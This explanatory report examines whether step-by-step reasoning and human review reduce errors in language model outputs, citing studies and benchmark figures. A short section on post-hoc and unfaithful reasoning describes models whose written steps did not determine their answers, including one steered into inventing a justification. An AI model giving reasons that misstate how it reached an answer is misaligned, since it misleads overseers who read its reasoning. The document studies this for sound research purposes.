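# Step-by-step reasoning and human review as safeguards against errors in AI outputs

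## What are the two safeguards, and what would count as working?

Step-by-step reasoning and human review are two safeguards against mistakes in the output of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In step-by-step reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. In human review, a person checks the answer before anyone relies on it. Developers build step-by-step reasoning into their strongest models, and organisations rely heavily on human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 74% of the 86 deployed AI systems Pan and colleagues studied relied mainly on human evaluation. Safeguards are necessary because models still invent facts, write flawed code and give misleading advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, concludes that current techniques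 do not reduce failure rates enough for many high-stakes uses.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Each token gets only a limited amount of computation, so a question that takes many steps to work out is hard to answer if the model has to answer immediately.

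A chain of thought, the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer, eases that limit because each step joins the text from which the model computes the next one. Anthropic's *Thinking*, its guide for developers who use Claude, gives an example. Asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the model first writes that 1071 is 2 × 462 + 147, then that 462 is 3 × 147 + 21, then that 147 is 7 × 21 with no remainder, so the answer is 21. Each line needs one easy division, and the next line can use its result. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the hidden steps can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands.

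The reasoning trace is the full text of those steps as the model produced them. Users of commercial products seldom see it. Anthropic returns at most a reasoning summary, a shortened version written by a different model, and developers using its newer models have to request even that. OpenAI also withholds the trace and supplies a summary on request. People who run OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models can read the trace, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) advises them to show users a summary, since the trace may contain harmful material or private instructions from the developer. Someone who checks the reasoning in an ordinary chatbot is therefore usually reading a summary written by another model.

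A post-hoc explanation, by contrast, is a justification that the model writes after its answer is fixed. It can look like reasoning, but it comes too late to change the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. One model immediately answered "sugar cube" and then interpreted every line to fit, explaining that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. A reasoning model went through the lines first, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and then chose the coffee bean.

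However, reasoning that appears before an answer did not necessarily determine it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) could often predict a small model's final answer from its internal activity before the model had written the first step. Whether a trace helped is therefore a separate question from whether it is faithful, meaning that the stated reasoning reflects what determined the answer.

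### What human review means

In human review, a person examines an AI output and can accept, correct or reject it before it takes effect. This is also called "human in the loop", though people use that phrase for many other arrangements too. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use the wider term "human oversight" for any mechanism by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. Arrangements that fit this definition can affect the error rate very differently.

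In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) sort human review by what happens if the reviewer does nothing. If a law firm uses AI to draft letters and a lawyer must approve each one before it goes out, they call her a gate. If the letters go out automatically while she watches and can stop one, they call her a switch. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes this kind of supervision as a cycle in which the overseer monitors the system, decides whether something is wrong, and either intervenes or leaves it alone.

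The firm could also have her read fifty of last week's letters. This kind of sample check is too late to stop letters already sent, although what she finds may lead the firm to adjust the system. If she instead reads fifty letters before their batch goes out, she can still stop the bad ones among them. For Baum and Laux, what matters is whether she can act before the output takes effect, not the length of the delay.

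Requiring human approval does not guarantee that anyone checks the output. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) states that a person who approves every output as a matter of routine provides no oversight. How well review works depends on what the reviewer notices, which depends partly on the kind of mistake.

### Four kinds of error

Suppose a tenant gives a model a twelve-page lease and asks when she may move out. The lease requires 90 days' notice, and she gives notice on 1 March. The model can go wrong in at least four ways:

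- It states a false fact: the notice period is 60 days.
- It makes a faulty inference: it has the 90 days and the 1 March right, and still concludes that she can leave on 30 April.
- It misreads the question and explains when the landlord may end the lease.
- It leaves something out. The date is correct, but there is no mention of the penalty for leaving in the first year.

The first of these is the most familiar form of hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or unsupported. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) makes the same distinction between factual errors, such as wrong dates, places or authors, and logical errors, where invalid or inconsistent steps lead to a faulty conclusion. Either kind can occur without the other. Cox and colleagues pushed a model's internal activity towards the answer "yes" on a question about sport, and the model supported its new answer by writing that Lionel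 Messi is a basketball player. A reader who checked only whether the conclusion followed from the premises would have accepted the answer. Conversely, in legal questions, many errors in the conclusion occur independently of any error in the premises, according to *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025).

A misread question is easy to overlook because the answer may be true and well argued. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025), which automates the sorting of model errors, puts misread questions in their own category, separate from misread source documents.

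Omissions are also awkward to check because there is no false sentence for the reviewer to notice. A reviewer can spot the bad arithmetic from the answer alone, but has to go back to the lease to find the missing penalty clause. Even so, people may not be especially bad at catching omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted mistakes. The physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, a quarter to a third of the time for each.

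### When review lowers the error rate

The effect of a check depends on four quantities. The first is the model's error rate, e. The second is the catch rate, c, the share of wrong outputs that the check both detects and corrects. The definition includes both because a reviewer can doubt an output and still accept it. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), which planted wrong scores among an AI's ratings of teaching videos, therefore measured separately whether experts disagreed with a planted score and whether they moved their own rating towards it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it, lowers c.

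The false alarm rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the check flags as wrong. A false alarm does not always do harm, because the reviewer may look the matter up and find that the model was right. The fourth quantity, h, is the chance that a false alarm leads the reviewer to change a right answer to a wrong one. In a yes-or-no task where the reviewer reverses every answer she doubts, h is 100%. If she always consults a reliable source first, h may be close to zero.

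After review, two groups of wrong answers remain. One consists of the model's errors that the reviewer missed, which make up e(1 − c) of all outputs. The other consists of right answers that the reviewer spoiled, which make up (1 − e)fh. So:

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)fh

As a hypothetical example, a reviewer might catch 60% of errors, wrongly flag 3% of correct answers, and introduce errors into half of the correct answers she flags.

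| Model's error rate (e) | Errors missed | Errors introduced | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.00% | 1.35% | 5.35% |
| 5% | 2.00% | 1.43% | 3.43% |
| 2.44% | 0.98% | 1.46% | 2.44% |
| 1% | 0.40% | 1.49% | 1.89% |

When the model's error rate (e) is 5%, review reduces errors to about 3.4%. When it is 1%, the same reviewer working in the same way increases them to about 1.9%. In that case, 100 of 10,000 answers are wrong and she fixes 60 of them (c = 60%), but she also doubts 297 of the 9,900 right answers (f = 3%) and spoils about 149 of those (h = 50%). Review breaks even when errors fixed equal errors introduced, ec = (1 − e)fh, which gives e = fh/(c + fh), or about 2.4% here.

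The value of human review also depends on how much step-by-step reasoning reduces errors. If reasoning cut a model's error rate from 5% to 1% and nothing else changed, a useful review would become harmful.

Measured values can be less favorable than the illustrative ones. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave 50 participants worked solutions, some with a planted mistake, and found false alarm rates between 7.7% and 20.8% depending on how the solution was laid out. With a false alarm rate of 8%, a catch rate of 30% (roughly what the physicians managed) and h still at 50%, the break-even point rises to about 12%. The two rates come from different tasks, so this figure isn't a forecast for either one, but it shows how much the break-even point can change.

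We also can't assume that c and f stay constant as the model improves. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) asked 801 people to judge pairs of faces. Most were pairs of strangers that commercial face recognition software had wrongly matched. At stricter security settings, where the software makes fewer false matches, people caught a smaller share of the false matches that remained. The strangers still matched at a strict setting are those the software scores as most alike, so it is not very surprising that people struggle with them too.

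In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling images missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as the targets became more common. By the same pattern, a better model, which makes errors rarer, should lower both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. Reviewers would then miss a larger share of the model's errors but wrongly flag fewer correct answers. With c at 40% and f at 1%, review of a model that is wrong 1% of the time would leave about 1.1% of answers wrong, almost the same as before review.

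The formula also leaves out the cost of review. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes it, treating review as worthwhile when it lowers the error rate by more than the cost of a review divided by the loss from an error. In the 5% example, review lowers the error rate by about 1.6 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about 63 times as much as a review.

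Even a check that finds every error is worth doing only above a certain error rate. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), the reviewer was an AI model. Looking up one line of a company's accounts took 3 minutes, and an error that slipped through led to a loss of 10 hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it was worth doing only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

If the check covers only a sample, the gain shrinks in proportion. At a model error rate of 5%, reviewing a tenth of the outputs before release lowers the overall rate only to about 4.8%. Sampling is more useful for estimating the model's error rate, e.

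### The two comparisons that matter

To measure what step-by-step reasoning contributes, researchers have to run the same model on the same questions with and without it. Comparing a reasoning model with a different model doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, since the two also differ in size and training. Cox and colleagues ran the same-model comparison on small models. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, got 65.4% of logical deduction questions right without a chain of thought and 89.6% with one. On judging whether social behaviour was acceptable, it got 89.8% right without a chain of thought and 88.6% with one.

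Outsiders can no longer run this test on some of the strongest models. Anthropic does not let developers turn thinking off on Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5, so the nearest substitute is to compare low and high effort settings. OpenAI does let developers set reasoning effort to "none" on some of its models.

To test whether human review works, researchers need to compare the same outputs with and without review. They must know which outputs were wrong to begin with, so they often plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the outputs. They also have to count the correct answers that reviewers changed to wrong ones. A trial that compares doctors with and without an AI assistant tests whether the assistant helps doctors, not whether their review improves its outputs.

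An organisation's own record of corrections is no substitute either, because it would be empty both if the model made no mistakes and if the reviewer missed them all. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that institutions see, and respond to, only the errors that review detects.

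## Does writing out the steps make a model's answers more accurate?

Writing out the steps makes answers much more accurate when a problem takes several calculations or logical steps. On many other tasks it raises accuracy by a percentage point or two, and on a few it makes no difference or lowers accuracy. Researchers found the large gains first, in 2022, using models with no special training in reasoning.

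### The first experiments

In 2022, people commonly showed a model a few example questions with their answers before asking it a new one. Wei, Wang and colleagues added the working to those examples in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). One question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. After an example that gave only the answer, the model replied that 27 were left. After an example with working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, eight worked examples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 17.9% to 56.9%.

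Writing out the steps helped only when the model was large and the problem was hard enough. On the same problems, the accuracy of a GPT-3 version with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) fell from 4.0% to 2.4%. Wei and colleagues noticed that small models tended to write fluent but illogical steps. On problems that take a single operation, the largest GPT-3's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 88.8%.

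Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the worked examples and put "Let's think step by step" before the answer. Adding that sentence raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. But on common-sense questions, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

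The size of a gain can also depend on how researchers ask for the answer without steps. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, Kojima and colleagues' model scored 12.7% without steps when the prompt ended with one phrase and 54.3% when it ended with another. Adding steps therefore looked like a gain of 42 points with the first phrase and a loss of 2 points with the second.

### Where the gains are concentrated

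Over the next two years, people began to use chain of thought for almost any task that seemed to require reasoning. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) checked whether the results justified this. They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared answers with and without a chain of thought, with 1,218 comparisons in total. The average gain was 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking where an object has moved), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without.

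They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets and saw the same pattern. In their account, writing out the steps helps mainly with problems that belong to an agreed formal system, such as "12 × 4". A question about where on a river you could hold a cup upright and catch water on a sunny day takes some thought, but it doesn't belong to such a system. MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, contains both sorts, and as much as 95% of the gain there came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. Several apparent exceptions contained hidden arithmetic or logic. For example, one test of spatial reasoning mostly required the model to count steps.

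Even the 0.7-point gain on other tasks may overstate the benefit of chain of thought. Sprague and colleagues point out that a model that writes out steps uses more computation than one that answers at once, and that a fair comparison would give both the same amount. But they studied models that were prompted to write out steps, so their results don't show how much a model gains from being trained to reason.

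### Correct on average, or correct every time?

By 2025, many models were writing out steps without being asked. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, tested whether asking for steps still helped. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Eight models answered each question 25 times under each of three conditions: told to answer directly, told to think step by step, and given neither instruction.

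Five of the eight models were not reasoning models. Thinking step by step generally improved their average accuracy compared with answering directly. The gains ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini, which could be due to chance, to 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Step-by-step requests took 35% to 600% longer.

Meincke and colleagues also counted the questions that a model got right in all 25 attempts. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 3.5 improved by 10.1% and GPT-4o showed no significant change. The other three models got worse, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the largest average gain, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which fell by 17.2%.

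Writing out the steps can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of questions it gets right every time. Suppose a model answers 100 questions 25 times each. Without steps, it always gets 50 of them right and the other 50 wrong, so its average accuracy is 50%. With steps, it gets each of the first 50 right 97% of the time and each of the others right 25% of the time, so its average accuracy rises to 61%. But a 97% chance of success on each attempt gives only a 47% chance of 25 successes in a row, so the model would now get only about 23 questions right all 25 times.

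Someone who asks a model a question once should care about its average accuracy. A benefits office that asks a model the same eligibility question hundreds of times should care more about consistency. If the model is right 97% of the time, a clerk who checks the first ten answers will probably find no errors, but some later applicants will still get a wrong answer. Taking a majority vote over several attempts would keep most of this variation out of the final answers, but it would cost several times as much.

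The remaining three models were reasoning models, and asking them for steps made little difference to their average accuracy, which rose by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini and fell by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The number of questions Gemini 2.5 Flash got right on every attempt fell by 13.1%. Answers from the three models took 20% to 80% longer. These models reason before answering whether or not the prompt asks them to, so the experiment measured only the effect of the instruction and doesn't show how much reasoning helps them.

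### Why written steps help

A model can do only a limited amount of computation per token because it has a fixed number of processing layers. A calculation in which each result depends on the previous one may need more sequential operations than the layers can perform before producing a token. Each extra token gives the model another pass through the layers.

The text also stores intermediate results, as in the greatest-common-divisor example. Sprague and colleagues tested how much this helps by separating planning from execution. A model first turned each question into a plan, written as a short Python program for maths problems or as logical formulas for logic problems. It then either stated the answer straight away or worked through the plan step by step. In another condition, ordinary software ran the plan.

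On many of the datasets, most of the gain came from working through the plan, especially on problems heavy in arithmetic, and little came from having a plan and then answering straight away. In most settings, ordinary software worked through the plan better than the model did. Written steps therefore seem to help a model mainly to carry out a plan, and for problems that a program can solve, a model does better to write the program and run it.

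Wei and colleagues tested whether the content of the steps mattered. In one condition, the model wrote only a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem. In another, it gave the answer first and the steps afterwards. Neither did noticeably better than answering directly, so for the models of 2022, the steps had to have content and come before the answer.

Training has since changed how models use their steps. Developers typically train a reasoning model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known solutions. The model writes many traces for each problem, and the program checks the final answer in each one. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the successful traces more likely. Over many rounds, this process, called reinforcement learning, favours whatever habits tend to lead to right answers, without anyone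 having to write example solutions. OpenAI reports that its models learn in this way to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) offers some evidence for that account by comparing reasoning models with "instruct" models, which answer without a long trace. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, the reasoning models recovered from a failure in their reasoning two to three times as often as the instruct models. On two tests that combine images with questions, their advantage came instead from making fewer logical failures (32–45%, against 53–55% for the instruct models). When there was no failure in the reasoning, both kinds of model were right 96–99% of the time. The instruct models did better on LogiQA2, a test that the paper describes as mainly pattern recognition. Because the two kinds of model were trained differently, the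 comparison can't isolate the effect of the written steps.

This kind of training usually rewards only the final answer, so a trace with a false or irrelevant step gets the same reward as a sound one if it reaches the right answer. Reasoning habits learned on maths and code may also work poorly on other tasks. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models did not reason at their best by default when recalling trivia. Telling them to think step by step helped, though the same models do not need that instruction for maths or coding. Further reinforcement learning, this time on trivia questions, also improved their recall.

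### Why reasoning helps with single facts

Reasoning can also help with trivia, though it is less obvious why, because a model can't work out facts such as the year in which Mary Engle Pennington entered the US National Inventors Hall of Fame. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models without search on 2,000 short factual questions from two datasets, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. All three did better with reasoning on than off. The researchers also let each model try every question up to 100 times, to see whether it could produce the right answer at all. In some cases, reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions that a model got right at least once. Questions that needed several steps benefited no more than simple ones, so breaking a question into parts can't be the main reason that reasoning helps.

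Gekhman and colleagues tested two other explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first was that the extra tokens help just by giving the model more computation. They replaced its reasoning trace with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and had the model answer from there. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. The model might have improved just because it was running in reasoning mode, so they also tried using the sentence only once. This helped less, which indicates that the amount of computation made a difference. On SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and declined from about 4,000.

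This seems to contradict Wei and colleagues' result with dots. A likely reason for the difference is that the models of 2022 weren't trained to use extra tokens, while modern reasoning models have had a lot of this training and may have learned to compute even while producing tokens with irrelevant content.

The second explanation was that recalling related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. To test it, the researchers extracted the facts from each reasoning trace and removed any that restated the question or gave the answer away. They turned reasoning off and gave the model the question with either the remaining facts or meaningless text of a similar length. The facts helped considerably more. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, the model named the wrong man. It answered correctly when given the list of facts about earlier kings, but named the seventh king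 when given the meaningless text.

How much each effect contributes is unclear. Gekhman and colleagues credit the recalled facts with most of the gain, based on results over many attempts, but extra computation may matter more on a single attempt. In a later part of the paper, ordinary reasoning traces gave 27.9% and 56.9% accuracy on the two datasets, only slightly above the figures for repeated filler.

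Recalling facts is risky because the model may invent them. Gekhman and colleagues used the same model, with web search switched on, to check every fact they could in 100 traces per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the traces with only true facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Traces with invented facts could end in wrong answers more often simply because hard questions cause both. The researchers therefore compared traces for the same question, and those with false facts were still less accurate. They did not insert false facts on purpose, so something else about a trace could still cause both the false facts and the wrong answer. Either way, if the model answered only from traces whose facts had all passed the check, its accuracy would rise from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified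 and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions.

Reasoning also helps much less with facts that a model never learned. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had learned but couldn't recall directly, and only 5–15% of the facts it hadn't learned. For a question about an obscure local regulation, giving the model the text of the regulation would probably help more than having it reason step by step.

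These studies qualify Sprague and colleagues' conclusion that steps add little outside maths and logic. Sprague and colleagues mostly used multiple-choice and short-answer tests, and models that wrote steps only when asked. In a multiple-choice test, the right answer is one of the options, so the model has less to retrieve.

### Current models with thinking on and off

Developers can't turn thinking off on Anthropic's newest models, so the more informative comparisons with thinking on and off involve models from spring 2026. The figures below for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 come from two Design for Online pages, *GPT-5.5 (Non-reasoning)* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 (high)* (2026), which republish results from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis itself lists similar scores for GPT-5.5 at a slightly higher setting, including 93.5% on GPQA Diamond. The figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus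 4.7 come from two pages on an anonymous listing site, *Claude Opus 4.7 (Non-reasoning, High Effort)* and *Claude Opus 4.7 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort)*, and deserve more caution.

| Test | GPT-5.5, off | GPT-5.5, high effort | Opus 4.7, off | Opus 4.7, max effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 76.8% | 93.2% | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| Very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 12.6% | 43.0% | 31.2% | 39.6% |
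| Scientific programming (SciCode) | 47.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 54.5% |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 46.1% | 71.6% | 43.6% | 58.6% |
| Reasoning over long documents (LCR) | 56.3% | 73.3% | 67.0% | 70.3% |
| Conversations that require actions (τ²-Bench) | 69.3% | 93.0% | 73.9% | 88.5% |
| Work at a computer terminal (TerminalBench Hard) | 49.2% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 51.5% |

Thinking raised GPT-5.5's score by between 9 and 30 points on every test. On GPQA Diamond, the test that Meincke and colleagues used, it added 16 points, far more than they got by asking reasoning models for steps. Opus 4.7 gained 15 points on two tests and much less on most of the others, and its score on the terminal test fell slightly. A model working in a terminal issues commands and reads the results as it goes, so it has intermediate results to build on even with thinking off. That may explain Opus 4.7's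 result, but GPT-5.5 gained almost 11 points on the same test.

A larger gain in points can remove a smaller share of a model's errors. GPT-5.5 gained 16 points on GPQA Diamond, which cut its error rate from 23.2% to 6.8% and removed about 70% of its mistakes. It gained 30 points on Humanity's Last Exam, but that removed only about a third of its mistakes because it had many more to begin with.

A small gain can also be worth having when a model is already accurate. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested whether Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, could produce the right set of links in a graph. Thinking raised the share of exact matches from 96.1% to 97.6%, which the paper describes as too small an improvement for the added cost. But the error rate fell from 3.9% to 2.4%, a drop of more than a third. At that error rate, the illustrative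 reviewer described earlier, who catches 60% of errors, would no longer reduce errors.

Narrower studies give some idea of which tasks benefit. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) had models sort astronomical observations into five classes, 1,500 in each run. Thinking added 7 to 12 points for Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and the largest Qwen3.5 model. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) tested how well models recognise feeling in text. Thinking helped in 12 of 14 comparisons when models chose from many fine-grained emotions, but gave mixed results on simpler tasks.

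On other tasks, thinking hardly changed accuracy. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) had models predict how particular people would answer survey questions. Thinking changed accuracy by at most 2 points and made runs take 3 to 21 times as long. On character-level tasks such as checking for palindromes, *SyntaxBench* (2026) found almost identical results for Google's Gemma4-31B with thinking on and off, and Qwen3.6-27B sometimes did worse with it on. Thinking can also reduce one kind of error while increasing others. When ByteDance's Doubao 1.6 wrote industrial code for *IndustryCode* (2026), thinking cut reasoning failures from 11.8% to 0.8% but made other kinds of errors more common.

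Most of these comparisons probably understate what written steps contribute, because models usually still write some steps with thinking turned "off". Meincke and colleagues found that many models work through a problem in the visible answer when they have no separate place to think. Some models can't turn thinking off completely. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash still reasons a little at its lowest setting, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't offer a setting that low.

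For the newest models, most of the available comparisons are between levels of effort. Artificial Analysis combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into a single index. On Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page, OpenAI's model from September 2026 scores as follows:

| Effort | Index score | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 8.0 |
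| Extra high | 55 | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 19.2 |

Going from low to medium effort adds 9 points and roughly doubles the time, while going from medium to max adds 5 more and roughly triples it. The spread also depends on the tests in the index. On an older version of the index, Artificial Analysis gave the same model 46 at low effort and 53 at max. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Non-reasoning)* page lists a score of 45 with reasoning off on a closely related version of the index, so low effort may be only slightly better than no reasoning.

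Gains also level off in Anthropic's models. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58 at low effort, 65 at extra high and 66 at max, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and used 11 times as many tokens at max as at low. On another version of the index, max scored one point below extra high.

ARC Prize sets abstract puzzles for AI systems. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), it reports that raising the model's effort from high to max left its score on the first set of puzzles at 97.5% and increased its score on the harder second set from 88.3% to 90.4%.

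## When does step-by-step reasoning add errors?

Thinking can raise a model's average accuracy even while turning some right answers into wrong ones. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted both the wrong answers that thinking corrected and the right answers that it made wrong. They tested five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, with thinking off and then on.

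| Model size (parameters) | Wrong both times | Corrected by thinking | Broken by thinking | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 62.98% | 12.32% | 5.38% | 19.32% |
| 4 billion | 48.06% | 12.15% | 5.83% | 33.96% |
| 8 billion | 36.08% | 11.74% | 7.50% | 44.68% |
| 14 billion | 30.43% | 10.45% | 6.75% | 52.36% |
| 32 billion | 28.60% | 10.22% | 6.27% | 54.92% |

The 8-billion-parameter model got 52.18% of the questions right without thinking and 56.42% right with it, a gain of about 4 points. It got 44.68% right both ways, 11.74% right only with thinking, and 7.50% right only without it. So with thinking, the model lost about one in seven of the answers it had gotten right without it. The largest model lost about one in ten, and the smallest more than one in five.

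Some of these answers would have changed anyway, since a model can answer the same question differently on two attempts. If it has a 50% chance of getting a question right in either mode, it will be right without thinking and wrong with it a quarter of the time. To find how many correct answers become wrong because of thinking itself, one would have to subtract the changes that occur between two runs in the same mode.

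### How thinking can lose a right answer

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that each step in a maths problem can produce a new result, whereas the answer to a trivia question usually depends on a fact that the model has to recall, and writing more text produces no new evidence about that fact. If the model can't reliably recall it, a longer trace gives more chances for a related but wrong fact to enter and influence everything the model writes afterwards.

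For example, when asked which country administers Christmas Island, the model correctly answered Australia without thinking, but with thinking it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. When thinking turned a right answer into a wrong one, the trace often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". A model might write the same phrases while correcting a real mistake, so they are at most a hint that something has gone wrong.

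Wang and colleagues' explanation fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding that traces with a false fact led to right answers less often. But false facts are only one cause of errors. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) sorts the errors that models made only when thinking was turned on into five groups: overanalysing or misinterpreting the question, applying a rule where it doesn't belong, reasoning correctly but carrying it out badly, stating false facts, and failing to settle on an answer. No single cause accounted for most of the errors, although false facts were more common in the Hunyuan model than in the others.

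### Predicting what happens next

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested models in artificial settings where a program can determine the right answer to every question. One setting is a grid of rooms containing balls, keys and doors. Perception questions are about what is there now, such as how many blue balls are in view or what colour the ball at a certain spot is. The model can answer them by reading the description carefully. Causal questions are about why something happened or what would happen next. In one level, floodwater advances one row at every step, and the model has to work out which squares will still be passable later.

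Thinking reduced Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on perception from 3.7% to 1.7% but increased its error rate on causal questions from 20.1% to 25.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. Its causal error rate rose from 19.7% to 24.0% at medium effort and 27.1% at maximum effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that a long simulation gives a model more chances to invent a plausible intermediate state instead of relying on what it has observed.

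However, Liu and colleagues' chess results show that simulation isn't always a problem. The causal questions in chess ask the model to imagine one or two moves and then say, for example, whether the king would be in check. Thinking cut GPT-5.5's error rate on these questions from 43% to 1%, but Opus 4.6's fell only from 50% to 48%. They limited answers without thinking to 256 tokens, so the comparison probably overstates how much thinking helped. But the same limit applied in the grid, where the Claude models did better on causal questions without thinking.

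The difference may be because chess has fixed rules, which models have seen many times in training, while the grid's rules are unfamiliar and vary between levels. Some gates stay open once triggered, while others lock again when the model removes the key. Some levels also have a notice board, which may be wrong. Even an accurate board can increase errors. In one level, Opus 4.6 without thinking was wrong 42.0% of the time with an accurate board and 28.4% without one.

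The extra causal errors seem to have come mostly from the three easier causal levels. The other six are in Liu and colleagues' list of the hardest tests, and thinking slightly reduced the average error rate across them, from about 31% to 29% for Opus 4.6 and from 30% to 28% for Sonnet 4.6. The extra errors could still have come mostly from the harder levels if the levels had very unequal numbers of questions.

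Thinking made little difference to GPT-5.5. Its causal error rate in the grid was 24.5% with thinking off and between 24.7% and 25.9% at the three effort levels tested. So the harm to the Claude models may depend on how Anthropic trained them.

### Questions that have no answer

Some questions have no right answer, and the model should say so. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested this with more than 60,000 names of things that don't exist. They recombined parts of real names to make new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Delta Air train crash", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then asked models whether each thing exists, what it means, when it dates from and where it comes from. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it gave information about the thing as though it were real.

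OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium reasoning effort than at low effort in all eight comparisons. For made-up terms, its hallucination rate fell from 55% to 41% on questions about meaning and from 73% to 44% on questions about place. These figures cover only answers the model finished. At medium effort, it often ran out of tokens while still reasoning, and if this happened mainly on questions where it would have hallucinated, the figures exaggerate the improvement.

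Jung and Gonen also report that reasoning models hallucinated more than other models. That comparison is less informative because the models differ in many ways besides reasoning. The highest rates came from Gemma 3 12B, which they classed as a non-reasoning model. It hallucinated on 87% of questions about what a made-up term means.

The problem persists in newer models. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash hallucinated on 42% of the questions about a term's meaning, compared with 33% for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. But when Jung and Gonen asked whether a made-up term exists, Gemini 3.6 Flash was wrong only 6% of the time. It is therefore better to ask a model whether an unfamiliar term exists before asking what it means.

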